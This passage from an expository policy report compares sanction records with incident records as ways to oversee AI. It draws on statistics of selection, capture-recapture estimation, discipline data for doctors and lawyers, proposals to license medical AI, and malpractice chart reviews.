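# Reporting sanctions versus reporting incidents as bases for AI oversight

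## How a failure gets into a record of penalties or a record of incidents

People who oversee a technology mostly rely on two kinds of record to find out how it fails. A sanction record lists an event only after an authority has imposed or agreed a penalty, such as a fine, a court sanction or a suspended permit. An incident record lists failures, harms and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not), and requires no finding of fault. Medicine, law, finance and aviation have kept one or both kinds of record for decades. Governments are now choosing between them, or combining them, for artificial intelligence (AI).

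A single failure can enter both records, one of them or neither. Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot for precedents and the chatbot invents a case. If the lawyer files it and a judge imposes a fine, the event enters a sanction record. If the lawyer checks the citation and deletes it, nobody has broken a rule, and only an incident record could include the event. If the lawyer files it and nobody notices, it enters neither record. The chatbot makes the same error in all three cases, but whether the error is recorded depends on a series of later steps, and some kinds of failure get through those steps far more easily than others.

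### Complaints, investigations, settlements and self-reports

Many registers fall between a record of penalties and a record of incidents. A complaint is an untested accusation. An open investigation shows that an authority took an accusation seriously enough to spend staff time on it. A settlement ends a case with an agreed penalty, usually without adjudication, the process by which a court, board or agency decides whether someone broke a rule. It belongs in a sanction record, but it is weaker evidence of what happened than a judgment, since a company may pay to end a case it would have won. A self-report comes from the person or company responsible. It can begin in an incident record and later become the main evidence in a penalty case, which gives a cautious company a good reason not to write one.

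Registers also differ in who files the reports. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, distinguished mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. Organisations file mandatory reports because a law requires them, individuals and groups may file voluntary reports under published guidelines, and citizen reports come from the public, journalists and watchdog groups. CSET judged each type inadequate alone and proposed using all three together. Part of its evidence came from health care, where voluntary reporting had missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare.

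### What each record is for

Penalties exist partly to deter. A person tempted to break a rule can weigh the gain against the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting it. A $100,000 fine imposed for one offence in 500 has an expected cost of only $200. *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998), a survey of the subject, gives the probability of detection a large place and covers mistakes, settlements and self-reporting as separate topics.

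Penalties also have to be fair. Someone stands to lose money or a livelihood, so the authority must state the charge, hear a defence and meet a standard of proof. These requirements keep false accusations out of the sanction record, along with true ones that nobody can prove. When the authority publishes the outcome, it warns the public. For example, a patient can look up whether a medical board has suspended a surgeon.

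Incident records are kept for learning and early warning. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed nine safety-critical industries in the United States, including nuclear power, rail and health care, for lessons that could apply to AI. Their working definition of an incident covers both harmful events and near misses, and they emphasize near misses because there are so many of them. In one hospital study they cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate is that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harmful events. The hospital percentages cover only reported incidents, so they depend on what made staff report or stay quiet, but it would take a very unusual pattern of reporting to reverse them.

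A penalty also requires a broken rule, so a record of sanctions is a poor place to look for kinds of failure that no rule covers. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) make this a main argument for incident reporting in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor requested. The report covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They argue that a reporting system can reveal new sources of harm without regulators having to list them beforehand. They also count warning users among its benefits, so either kind of record can warn the public.

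Nuclear power offers an example of learning from events that caused no serious harm. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an advocacy group, pointed out that many near misses at American reactors in 2012 involved design and operating problems that had existed for years, sometimes decades. The plants' own tests and inspections should have found these problems but had not. The group wanted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to review the violations behind each near miss and ask whether its routine inspections could have caught them sooner, which would make the near miss evidence about the inspectors as well as the plant.

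Learning from failures and punishing them conflict, because an engineer who risks a fine for what a report reveals has reason to keep quiet. Wei and Heim found that systems built for both purposes are rare. One common remedy is reporter protection, which promises confidentiality or a reduced penalty to those who report, as in aviation's confidential reporting scheme. In a survey of health-care providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to file reports that were protected from legal discovery.

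Wei and Heim break the design of a reporting system into seven dimensions:

| Dimension | Choices |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning, or accountability for harm |
| Actors | Who submits reports and who receives them: users, victims, employees, companies, outside parties, governments |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security |
| Level of risk materialisation | A hazard in the system, a situation that exposes it, a near miss or a harm event |
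| Enforcement | Voluntary, or mandatory by law |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous |
| Post-reporting actions | Sharing information, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action |

Several of these choices help determine the reporting threshold, the condition an event must meet before anyone has to report it. Small gaps in a threshold can matter a good deal. Wei and Heim cite research by Kesari (2023) on American data-breach laws, some of which exempted encrypted data. Companies in those states did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the decryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the gap.

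### The steps from a failure to a penalty

Selection is the general name for the steps of detection, reporting and pursuit that decide which failures reach a record. For a penalty the steps multiply:

P(sanction) = P(failure) × P(detected | failure) × P(pursued | detected) × P(penalised | pursued)

The vertical bar means "given that". P(failure) is the chance that a given use of the system goes wrong. The next term is the chance that the authority finds out about a failure that has happened. Then comes the chance that it opens a case over a failure it knows about, and last the chance that the case ends in a penalty, whether by adjudication or by settlement. An incident report has a shorter route:

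P(report) = P(failure) × P(noticed | failure) × P(reported | noticed)

A failure can enter the incident record without anyone deciding to bring a case or proving fault. Both formulas cover only real failures. False accusations and mistaken reports would need separate terms, and the incident record probably contains more of them because entry is easier.

Statisticians call this sort of problem partial observability. In 1980 Dale Poirier analysed a model with two yes-or-no outcomes in which an observer never sees either outcome separately. *Identification in multivariate partial observability probit* (Poirier, 2014) later summarised the model as one in which the data contain only the product, z = y1 × y2. If y1 means "a failure happened" and y2 means "someone detected it", a recorded case (z = 1) means that both are true. A blank (z = 0) can mean that nothing went wrong, or that something went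 wrong and nobody saw it.

The economist Jonathan Feinstein developed a family of models for violations and their detection, which he set out in Feinstein (1990), in *Detection Controlled Estimation*. A year later Feinstein (1991), in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection*, applied the idea to audits by the US Internal Revenue Service from 1982 and 1985. For a tax return on which the examiner found nothing, the model has

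P(nothing found) = P(no evasion) + P(evasion) × P(not detected | evasion)

and the second half of the sum is what a naive reading of the audit files leaves out. Feinstein also let examiners find part of the evasion on a return, which earlier versions had ruled out. He estimated that the average examiner found about half. To get from detected evasion to total evasion in the 1985 data, one multiplied by 1.96.

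Feinstein warned that these absolute detection rates needed caution, for a reason that applies to any attempt to work backwards from a record. When the same factors drive both the violation and its detection, their effects on each are very hard to separate. According to the Stata documentation for *bivariate probit with partial observability*, the two sets of effects may not even be identifiable in that case, meaning that no amount of data would separate them. An analyst needs a factor that affects detection but not the failure itself. Feinstein could use differences between examiners, because he was able to estimate a separate detection rate for 43 of them in each year, and the rates varied widely.

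Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, had earlier applied the same approach to more than 1,000 reactor inspections. The models account for differences in how much inspectors detect and for violations that persist from one inspection to the next. Feinstein then examined how undetected violations related to abnormal occurrences at the plants, in effect using an incident record to check an enforcement record.

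Ignoring detection can lead to wrong conclusions about what causes fraud, as well as make the total too small. Wang (2005), in *Securities Fraud*, showed that a single factor can push the commission of fraud and its detection in opposite directions. If a feature of a company makes fraud more likely but harder to detect, the number of detected cases might not change, and someone studying only those cases would conclude that the feature was harmless.

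### A worked example with two kinds of failure

A hypothetical example shows how strong selection can be. An AI system fails 1,000 times in a year, in two distinct ways, or failure modes. Mode A causes 900 of the failures, each doing a little harm to people who have no contact with one another. Mode B causes the other 100, which are easy to see.

| | Mode A | Mode B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 900 | 100 |
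| Chance of detection | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Chance of pursuit once detected | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Chance of a penalty once pursued | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected penalties | 1.8 | 20 |
| Overall chance of an incident report | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Expected incident reports | 90 | 60 |

Mode B accounts for 10% of the failures but 92% of the sanction record. An overseer who saw only the penalties would wrongly conclude that mode B was the system's one problem. The incident record is much more accurate, but mode B still makes up 40% of its entries, four times its real share.

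A mode B failure is 100 times as likely as a mode A failure to end in a penalty. Detection contributes a factor of four. Pursuit contributes a factor of 25, because an authority with limited staff has little reason to open a case over a small harm to one person. The courts or boards in this example add nothing to the imbalance, since half of all pursued cases end in a penalty in both modes. Even if the authority detected every mode A failure and changed nothing else, it would impose 9 penalties for them, and mode B would still make up 69% of the sanction record.

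Deterrence depends on the same odds. A failure in mode A has a one-in-500 chance of being fined, so a $100,000 fine has an expected cost of $200 per failure, compared with $20,000 in mode B.

Real surveillance data show this pattern too. *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017*, a study of whooping cough, started from the expectation that milder cases in older patients are less likely to be tested, to test positive and to be reported. Each step would reduce these cases' share of the record, and the reductions would multiply.

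### Why a rising count is hard to read

Suppose the incident record grows from 150 entries to 240 the following year, and all the extra entries belong to mode A. Mode A failures may have doubled to 1,800 while people went on reporting 10% of them. Or there may still have been 900 failures, with people reporting 20% because someone had built a better form or a newspaper had run a story. Both explanations give 180 mode A reports. The sanction record is little help in choosing between them, since a doubling of mode A failures would add about two penalties to a total of 22, and chance alone could produce an increase that small.

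The sanction count can also jump without any change in the system. If the authority decided to pursue 20% of the mode A failures it detected, up from 2%, penalties would rise from about 22 to 38. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* (Buechel and Muehlheusser) makes the general point that when a supervisor delegates monitoring and outsiders see only detections, quite different levels of misbehaviour can produce identical figures, depending on how closely the monitor was looking.

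How much this matters depends on the field, because reporting rates vary widely. One study cited by Wei and Heim estimated that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that compliance with reporting adverse reactions to vaccines is low, even where reporting is mandatory. A low reporting rate distorts comparisons between years less if it stays constant. If 10% of failures reach the record in both years, the ratio of the two counts equals the ratio of failures. If there is more than one failure mode, the rate has to stay constant within each one.

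Even a perfect count of failures can rise simply because people used the system more. To get a failure rate, one must divide the count by exposure, the amount of use in miles, patients or queries. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) estimated how many conversations involved a user in the United States seeking support about suicide or self-harm and an AI chatbot encouraging it or failing to discourage it. Their estimate rose from 2.4 million conversations in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. But the number of conversations in which users sought such support rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from about 60% to about 33%. Over the same period, matching entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news reports, rose from two to twelve.

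The raw count grew sixfold, the estimated harm grew by about two-thirds and the estimated rate of harm nearly halved. The rate is the least certain of these figures because nobody counted the conversations. Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's published figures on how its own models respond in difficult conversations to every chatbot on the market, and the fall in the rate comes entirely from those figures. When they ran a simulation using their rough margins of error, 59% of the outcomes showed more use with less harm per use, about 32% showed no clear trend and about 10% showed both use and harm per use rising. They could often estimate even less about deliberate misuse, because attackers do not announce their attempts and failed attacks go unreported. Without a usable count of attempts, they could not classify the trends in cyberattacks and deepfake scams.

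Penalty counts need a denominator as much as incident counts do, but dividing by exposure doesn't correct for selection. In the example above, a rate of two penalties per million uses could result from 1,000 mode A failures or 10 mode B failures per million uses.

### Estimating the total from two lists

An overseer with both records can try to estimate how many failures are in neither. The method, capture–recapture, goes back to at least 1787 according to *Population Size Estimation From Capture-Recapture Studies Using shinyrecap*, and ecologists took it up more than a century later to count animals. They caught some, marked them, let them go, and looked at how many marked ones turned up in a second catch. With two lists of events the formula, as given in *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010*, is

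N = n1 × n2 / overlap

where n1 and n2 are the lengths of the lists and the overlap is the number of events on both. The reasoning is that if one list is a fair sample of all events, then the share of its entries that also appear on the other list tells you how complete the other list is.

In the worked example, n1 is 21.8 penalties and n2 is 150 incident reports. If a penalty doesn't change the chance of an incident report within each mode, the expected overlap is 10% of the 1.8 mode A penalties plus 60% of the 20 mode B penalties, or 12.18. The formula gives 21.8 × 150 / 12.18, or about 270 failures, but the true number is 1,000. The two records together contain about 160 different failures, so about 840 are missing from both, while the estimate implies that about 110 are.

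The estimate is wrong because the sanction record is a very unrepresentative sample of failures. Nearly all of its entries are mode B failures, which people tend to report, so 56% of the penalised failures also appear in the incident record. The formula uses 56% as the completeness of the whole incident record, which is actually 15%. Reports and penalties are independent within each mode but strongly linked across the two modes combined, because whatever makes a failure visible makes it more likely to be both reported and penalised. *Estimating prevalence of post-war health disorders using multiple systems data* explains that when events differ in their chances of capture, the lists become positively dependent, and an estimate that assumes independence is biased. Positive dependence makes the estimate too low.

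Estimating each mode separately corrects the error. It gives 1.8 × 90 / 0.18 = 900 for mode A and 20 × 60 / 12 = 100 for mode B, and the sum is right. The study of homeless deaths used separate estimates for groups where its two sources differed in their mix of age, sex, season or place. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) divides incidents at sea into strata such as periods or regions before estimating how many no reporting system recorded. But separate estimates require knowing that mode A exists and being able to sort events into it. Real overlaps are also whole numbers, so with an expected overlap of 0.18, mode A would have no event on both lists in about five years out of six, and the formula would then divide by zero. It may be wiser to treat the pooled figure of 270 as a lower bound. The whooping-cough researchers similarly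 chose an estimator that gives a lower bound.

Even sorting by mode works only if failures come to light separately for the two records, which is a generous assumption. Suppose instead that a failure can enter either record only if the same group of people notices it. They notice 180 mode A failures and 80 mode B failures, some of which lead to a report, a penalty or both. The numbers of penalties and reports stay the same as before, but the overlap rises to 0.9 for mode A and 15 for mode B. The separate estimates are now 180 and 80, which add up to the 260 failures that anyone noticed. The method misses the other 740.

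The estimate is even less reliable when lists copy from one another. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus (2026)*, a paper on a merged dataset of aviation accidents, describes a plan to check the dataset against two well-known global compilations and estimate how many accidents all three had missed. The plan failed because the dataset already included both compilations, and no statistical adjustment for dependence could separate them again. The same would happen if the people maintaining an incident record added every penalty they read about. In the example, the incident record would grow to about 160 entries, all 22 penalties would appear in both records, and the formula would return 160, as if nothing were missing.

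Shielding people from a penalty when they file a report can have the opposite effect, because fewer failures then appear on both lists and the smaller overlap raises the estimate. If the overlap in the example halved while the lists stayed the same length, the estimate would rise from 270 to about 540, which is closer to the truth only by coincidence. An overseer with only two lists cannot tell which of these effects is present. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* notes that assessing dependence between sources always requires at least one additional source, and recommends a minimum of three.

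## Professional discipline: doctors and lawyers

When an American hospital suspends a surgeon for two months over poor work, it must report the suspension to the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB), a federal register that opened in 1990. Congress wanted to stop doctors who had lost their position in one state from starting again in another where nobody knew. No federal law requires similar reporting for lawyers, but state disciplinary agencies publish counts of complaints and penalties. Together, these sources provide figures for several of the steps between a failure and a penalty.

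### What enters the National Practitioner Data Bank

The National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB) holds malpractice payments, licensing penalties, restrictions on hospital privileges (a doctor's permission to treat patients at a particular hospital), actions by professional bodies and the Drug Enforcement Administration, and exclusions from public health programmes, according to Birmingham Medical News' *Understanding the New National Practitioner Data Bank Reporting Requirements*. Insurers report the payments, state boards the licensing penalties and hospitals the restrictions. NPDB rules require them to file within 30 days, even if the doctor is appealing. Hospitals must report doctors and dentists, but NPDB guidance lets them choose whether to report anyone else, so a hospital's action against a nurse may not appear in the data bank.

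Hospitals must consult the register when a doctor applies for privileges and every two years after that. Licensing boards and other registered organisations can use it too, and doctors can see their own entries. Patients cannot, because the Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986, the law behind the register, made the contents confidential. Researchers get only a version without names. One argument for secrecy is that outsiders could easily misread the entries, especially settlements, which under the Act create no presumption of malpractice. A patient can usually look up a state board's penalty, but not a hospital's decision to stop a surgeon from operating.

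A hospital must report an action to the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB) only if it restricts a doctor's privileges for more than 30 days and concerns the doctor's competence or conduct. NPDB rules exclude disputes over advertising, fees or pay. If two hospitals suspend surgeons for the same error, one for 28 days and the other for 35, only the second suspension appears in the NPDB. A hospital that wants to keep a surgeon, or avoid being sued by one, has a good reason to limit the suspension to 30 days.

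In 2017 a federal court held that a hospital did not have to report an order for a colleague to supervise a doctor's work, because the order might not last more than 30 days. According to AHRA's *The National Practitioner Data Bank Guidebook Provides Clarity on Reportable Events*, the NPDB clarified in 2018, apparently in response to this ruling, that any restriction lasting longer than 30 days must be reported, however the hospital words it. Hospitals must also report a doctor who gives up privileges during an investigation or to avoid one.

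Insurers report malpractice payments of any size, but only if the claim or settlement names a practitioner. If the patient's lawyer drops the surgeon from the claim and the hospital alone pays, the surgeon gets no entry in the register. Critics call this the corporate shield. As a result, the register can include a careful doctor because of a small payment on a weak claim, but omit a doctor whose serious error led to a large payment.

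### Hospitals that had never reported a doctor

*Hospitals Drop the Ball on Physician Oversight* (Levine and Wolfe, 2009), written for the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, found that nearly half of all hospitals had not reported a single doctor to the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB) in more than 17 years. According to the Massachusetts Nurses Association's summary, *Hospitals not reporting to NPDB*, hospitals had filed only 11,221 reports by December 2007, one-eighth of what the government had expected. That is about 650 a year nationwide.

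In a statement quoted by Good Morning America, the American Hospital Association objected that the number of reports doesn't measure danger to patients. This is partly right. With roughly 5,800 hospitals, the average was about two reports each, so some hospitals would have none by chance. But if all hospitals had been equally likely to file, only about one in seven would have had none. Differences in size explain some of the gap between that share and the actual one, since a hospital with ten doctors may have had nobody to report. The government's forecast could also have been too high. The totals alone don't show whether hospitals had good doctors or failed to report bad ones.

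In 1995 the inspector general of the federal health department found that about three-quarters of hospitals had reported nobody to the NPDB in its first three years or so, but this didn't show whether they had anyone to report. *VA Health Care* (2017), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, examined that question at five medical centres for military veterans. Auditors went through the centres' files and found nine practitioners who should have been reported. The centres had reported one of them to the NPDB and none to the state licensing boards, because officials had misunderstood the reporting rules or hadn't known about them. Five centres are far too few to estimate a national rate, but the auditors started from the hospitals' own findings, so they could establish that required reports were missing.

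Missing reports can affect patients. Good Morning America described a doctor who operated in Hawaii in 2001 without monitoring by colleagues, despite earlier problems in Oklahoma and Texas.

### From a complaint to a penalty against a lawyer

The American Bar Association (ABA), the national lawyers' association, surveys state disciplinary agencies. Its figures for 2003, as reported by LawNext (2005), show that agencies received 119,863 complaints and had another 32,422 left over from the year before. They dismissed more than 62,000 at once, because the complaint described no misconduct or the agency had no jurisdiction, and about 45,000 more after an investigation. They publicly sanctioned 3,725 lawyers and privately sanctioned 2,495, so clients could not see about two-fifths of the sanctions.

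Later figures show a similar pattern. Lawyers Mutual's *Check Out These ABA Stats on Lawyer Discipline Nationwide* reports 83,073 complaints in 2018 and 2,872 lawyers publicly disciplined, of whom 1,374 were suspended and 631 lost their licences. The Federalist Society's *Profile of the Legal Profession* reports 2,308 disciplined lawyers in 2019, about 0.2% of those in practice. Some states publish more recent figures, including California (State Bar of California, *Annual Discipline Report, Fiscal Year 2025*, 2025) and Ohio (Ohio Board of Professional Conduct).

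| Place and year | Complaints or cases opened | Result | Results per 100 complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2003 | 119,863 | 3,725 lawyers publicly sanctioned | 3.1 |
| United States, 2018 | 83,073 | 2,872 lawyers publicly disciplined | 3.5 |
| California, year to June 2024 | 18,156 | 229 lawyers disciplined | 1.3 |
| California, year to June 2025 | 21,205 | 154 lawyers disciplined | 0.7 |
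| Ohio, 2025 | 4,306 | 44 formal complaints filed | 1.0 |

These ratios are not the odds that a particular complaint succeeds, because one lawyer may attract many complaints and cases are slow. Cases that reached California's disciplinary court in the year to June 2025 had taken 757 days on average. The states also define the stages differently. Ohio investigated 82% of its grievances in 2025, whereas Massachusetts referred only about 5% of 3,773 complaints for formal investigation, according to The Practice's *After the Complaint* (2026). Ohio is probably not sixteen times as strict, since Massachusetts has an intake office that deals with most complaints, and its work isn't classed as investigation.

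Sanctions can fall while complaints rise, as happened in California in the last two years. Cases opened rose by 17%, and the number of disciplined lawyers fell by a third. Meanwhile, the State Bar had fewer staff and had expanded diversion, in which a lawyer accepts a warning or agrees to conditions and avoids discipline. It closed 745 minor cases this way, nearly five times the number of lawyers it disciplined. Someone who saw only the penalties might think that lawyers' conduct had improved.

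Different kinds of fault escape sanction at different steps. Some never lead to a complaint, because a client may not know that the lawyer missed a good argument, and a client whose lawyer helped with a fraud has no wish to report it. Poor communication accounted for 23% of complaints in Mississippi in 2024–2025, and neglect for another 12%, but an intake office can often settle such matters with a phone call. Minor first offences then go to diversion, which 35 jurisdictions offer, according to a 2023 paper cited in The Practice.

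Cases against lawyers that reach a formal charge mostly involve dishonesty. Illinois's disciplinary commission, the ARDC, reported that 67% of its formal complaints in 2023 alleged fraud or deception and 31% arose from a lawyer's criminal conduct or conviction. In Ohio's 2025 figures, neglect was the most common allegation, at 20%, and misrepresentation made up 5%. The comparison is rough because the two states use different categories. Still, a law school that planned its teaching from formal charges would concentrate on theft and lying, although clients complain far more often about lawyers who don't do the work or don't call back.

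The agencies learn a lot from the cases they don't punish. In 2023 investigators in Massachusetts noticed that they were closing more files with a warning and a referral for help, a pattern that a list of sanctions would not have shown. In response, they set up a diversion programme in which a lawyer meets each person and arranges the right support.

### Which lawyers receive penalties

Lawyers who work alone or in small firms are heavily over-represented among those disciplined. *Addressing Perceived Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Attorney Discipline* (Fortney and Zirke, 2025) collects several explanations, only some of which imply that these lawyers behave worse. They often handle divorces, criminal charges and bankruptcies, which leave many clients unhappy. They have fewer colleagues to catch a mistake and less money to defend themselves. An individual client may have no remedy except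 a complaint, while a company can move its business to another firm.

Discipline can also push lawyers into small practices. The Practice describes research by Kyle Rozema, who found that disciplined lawyers often leave firms and then work alone or in small groups with little oversight. These moves may explain part of the link between small firms and discipline.

The best data on race come from a 2019 study for the State Bar of California, in which the sociologist George Farkas followed 116,363 lawyers who joined the bar between 1990 and 2009. Among Black men, 3.2% had been on probation and 3.9% had been disbarred or had resigned with charges pending. The figures for white men were 0.9% and 1.0%. Black men received more complaints, faced more investigations and were less likely to be represented by a lawyer, and these differences statistically accounted for the gap. Law360's *The Bar's Unasked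 Question About Race and Atty Discipline* reports that, in the same data, 12% of Black men had ten or more complaints against them, compared with 4% of white men.

In a simulation where Black men received the same number of complaints as white men, the probation rate for Black men fell from 3.2% to 1.4% and their disbarment rate from 3.9% to 1.6%. Equalizing complaints, the first step in the process, removed nearly four-fifths of each gap. The simulation does not explain why the complaints differed. More misconduct would produce more complaints, but so would clients who were quicker to complain about a Black lawyer, or a type of practice with angrier clients. Because of partial observability, complaint counts alone cannot distinguish these causes.

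State Bar staff considered a lawyer's old complaints when deciding whether to investigate a new one, even if they had closed the old ones without discipline. An unproven accusation could thus raise the chance of a later penalty. After a review of the Farkas findings, California began archiving most closed complaints after five years. In 2023 Black lawyers made up 3% of the state's lawyers and 3% of those disciplined, though one year of data is weak evidence about careers that last decades. Women were 42% of lawyers and 18% of those disciplined.

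Regulators' choices about which cases to pursue can distort the disciplinary record as much as complaints do. Tom Girardi, a famous Los Angeles lawyer who stole millions of dollars from clients, had more than 150 complaints against him before the State Bar took formal action. While the State Bar was closing seven of those cases, it was investigating Chima Anyanwu, a Black lawyer who worked alone and had withdrawn a $4,000 fee from a client account five weeks late. All the clients had received their money. Anyanwu got a 30-day suspension and two years of probation for this and two other small infractions. The *Los Angeles Times*, whose reporting Fortney and Zirke draw on, blamed pressure from state legislators to keep the backlog small, which gave the State Bar a reason to favor simple cases over complicated ones.

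In California, cases can also start without a complaint, because banks must notify the State Bar whenever a payment overdraws an account that a lawyer holds for clients, even if the bank covers the payment. These notices form a small incident record inside a disciplinary system. An analysis of more than 100,000 notices from 1991 to 2018 found that larger overdrafts above $100 were less likely to lead to discipline. One staff lawyer's explanation was that a large overdraft is usually an isolated mistake, while repeated small ones suggest misconduct. A rule requiring banks to report only large overdrafts would have missed many of the worst cases.

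### What a tested entry is good for

Despite these gaps, an entry in a disciplinary record gives an employer or a licensing board a named person who has usually had a chance to answer the accusation, which a pile of complaints does not. In Massachusetts, a committee of two lawyers and one member of the public hears the evidence, and either side can appeal at every stage. A hospital that refuses a surgeon because of a proven record of harm can defend the decision in court. Refusing one because of an anonymous report would be less fair and much harder to defend.

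However, some entries have been tested more thoroughly than others. The NPDB accepts settlements, resignations during an investigation and emergency suspensions that are not yet final. Even a full hearing may not settle a case. California charged Drexel Bradshaw in 2016 over the handling of an elderly client's money. The first court recommended disbarment, but an appeal panel cleared Bradshaw of everything in 2018. After the state's Supreme Court sent the case back, the panel recommended a six-month suspension. The Supreme Court ordered disbarment in July 2025. For much of those nine years, someone who relied on completed penalties would not have known about the case.

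There is good evidence that discipline reflects lasting habits. *Disciplinary Action by Medical Boards and Prior Behavior in Medical School*, by Maxine Papadakis and colleagues (2005), compared 235 graduates of three medical schools whom state boards had disciplined between 1990 and 2003 with 469 undisciplined graduates, matched by school and approximate graduation year. Unprofessional behaviour appeared in the student files of 39% of the disciplined doctors and 19% of the others.

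The study's results are odds ratios. The odds are the number of people with a feature divided by the number without it, which gives 0.39/0.61 for the disciplined doctors and 0.19/0.81 for the controls. The ratio of the two is about 2.7, or 3.0 after adjustment (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 4.8). For severe irresponsibility, such as missing clinics or failing to follow up on patients, the odds ratio was 8.5, though the interval was wide (1.8 to 40.1). For a severely limited ability to improve, such as not accepting criticism, it was 3.1 (1.2 to 8.2). Poor grades and low admission scores had weaker links to later discipline.

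This makes an entry useful to the next employer, because people tend to take their habits with them. But student files are not a good way to pick out future offenders. If boards eventually disciplined one graduate in 100, only about 2% of students with unprofessional behaviour in their files would face discipline. The study also measured discipline, not harm to patients. A student who argues with teachers may become a doctor who argues with patients and investigators, and so gets more complaints than a polite colleague who makes the same errors.

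### Licensing an AI system like a doctor

Some researchers want to license medical AI much as doctors are licensed. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar, Stern and colleagues (2025) proposed this for generative AI, whose range of tasks fits poorly with rules for single-purpose medical devices. *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, from Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, sets out the details. An AI system would pass examinations and work under supervision in selected hospitals, like a medical resident. It would then receive a licence for particular tasks, and each hospital would decide which of those tasks to allow.

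Under the proposal, "digital boards" would handle complaints and could put a system on probation, order changes, or suspend or revoke its licence. Their sanction record would be a public database of disciplined models and the plans for correcting them. This would be more open than the NPDB, but the case for secrecy is weaker for a model, which has no livelihood or private life to protect. People could learn more from the correction plans than from the length of a suspension. The boards would also repeat the tests each year and review data on clinical performance, so they would not depend on complaints alone.

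Other proposals would leave more out of the sanctions record. In an interview with Penn LDI, the researcher Bergman described licences that expire after one or two years. A developer whose system was performing badly could let its licence lapse, leaving no penalty to record. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would create a licensing board but require a two-thirds vote for any rule that restricts what AI may do or limits market entry. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, another model bill, does not treat software as a clinical AI service merely because it advises a licensed professional who makes the final decision. If a doctor follows bad advice from such software, any discipline would fall on the doctor.

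State medical boards already take this approach. According to Law360, guidance from their national federation holds doctors responsible even when an employer supplies the AI. Courts likewise fine lawyers who file citations invented by a chatbot. If the same software led 50 doctors to make the same mistake, the register might contain 50 entries about careless doctors and none about the software.

Naming the software instead is hard because one company may build the underlying model, another may adapt it and a third may add tools. *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence* (Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye, 2025), an editorial on the Bressman proposal, lists the choice of a responsible party among the main difficulties. An entry would at least have to identify the model, its version and the changes each company had made. Otherwise the same fault could return under another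 product name, much as a disciplined doctor might resume practice in another state.

A doctor can work in only a few places, but a developer can install identical copies of a model in hundreds of hospitals. One well-documented failure is therefore more informative for a model than for a doctor, because every copy may have the same fault. Identical copies also make the 30-day threshold a bad rule for AI. Suppose 200 hospitals each switch off a faulty model for ten days while the developer repairs it. The restrictions add up to 2,000 days, but none of them reaches the threshold.

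Model updates can also make a disciplinary record out of date. The Papadakis study found signs of later trouble in medical school files, and California's bar has approved a plan, still subject to further approval, to erase penalties short of disbarment after eight years without another. These long timescales make sense for people, who change slowly. A developer can change a model overnight, so an old penalty may concern a fault that no longer exists, and a clean record may belong to a version that nobody uses any more. A hospital can't put a surgeon back in front of the same patient to see whether the error happens again, but it can often run the same case on a new version of a model if someone kept the patient's data, the instructions and the model's answer. An incident report could include these, whereas a notice of suspension normally would not.

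## Medical malpractice: claims, reviewed charts and hospital incident reports

A patient who thinks a doctor's mistake caused an injury can demand compensation by making a malpractice claim. At first, the claim is only an accusation. If an insurer settles it or a court orders payment, it becomes a paid claim, and the payment works much like a penalty. Hospitals also run incident reporting systems, where staff can describe what went wrong whether or not anyone was at fault. Both kinds of record are unusually easy to check in medicine, because several teams of researchers have read patients' charts to count injuries and then looked up which ones had led to a claim or a report.

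### Counting injuries from patients' charts

The best-known of these reviews, the Harvard Medical Practice Study, covered patients who left hospitals in New York State in 1984. Brennan, Leape and colleagues reviewed 30,121 randomly chosen charts from 51 hospitals (*Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients*, 1991). Nurses and records analysts screened every chart for signs of trouble and found some in about a quarter of them. Two doctors then independently read each of those charts, looking for adverse events. These were injuries that were caused by medical treatment rather than the disease, and that prolonged the hospital stay or left the patient disabled at discharge. An adverse event counted as negligent if the care fell below the standard expected of doctors in that community.

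By these definitions 3.7% of hospital stays involved an adverse event. Negligence caused 27.6% of the adverse events, so about one stay in 100 involved a negligent injury. For the 2.7 million patients discharged in New York that year, this comes to 98,609 injuries, 27,179 of them negligent. Negligence caused 22% of the injuries that healed within a month and 51% of the deaths.

Chart reviews have gaps of their own. Charts contain little about careless treatment that happened to hurt nobody, so the study could not count near misses. Doctors also found negligence hard to judge. When a second team reread charts from two of the hospitals, its verdicts on negligence matched the original ones 93% of the time. That sounds high, but negligence is so rare that the two teams would have matched about 91% of the time by chance. Statisticians allow for this with a measure called kappa:

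κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

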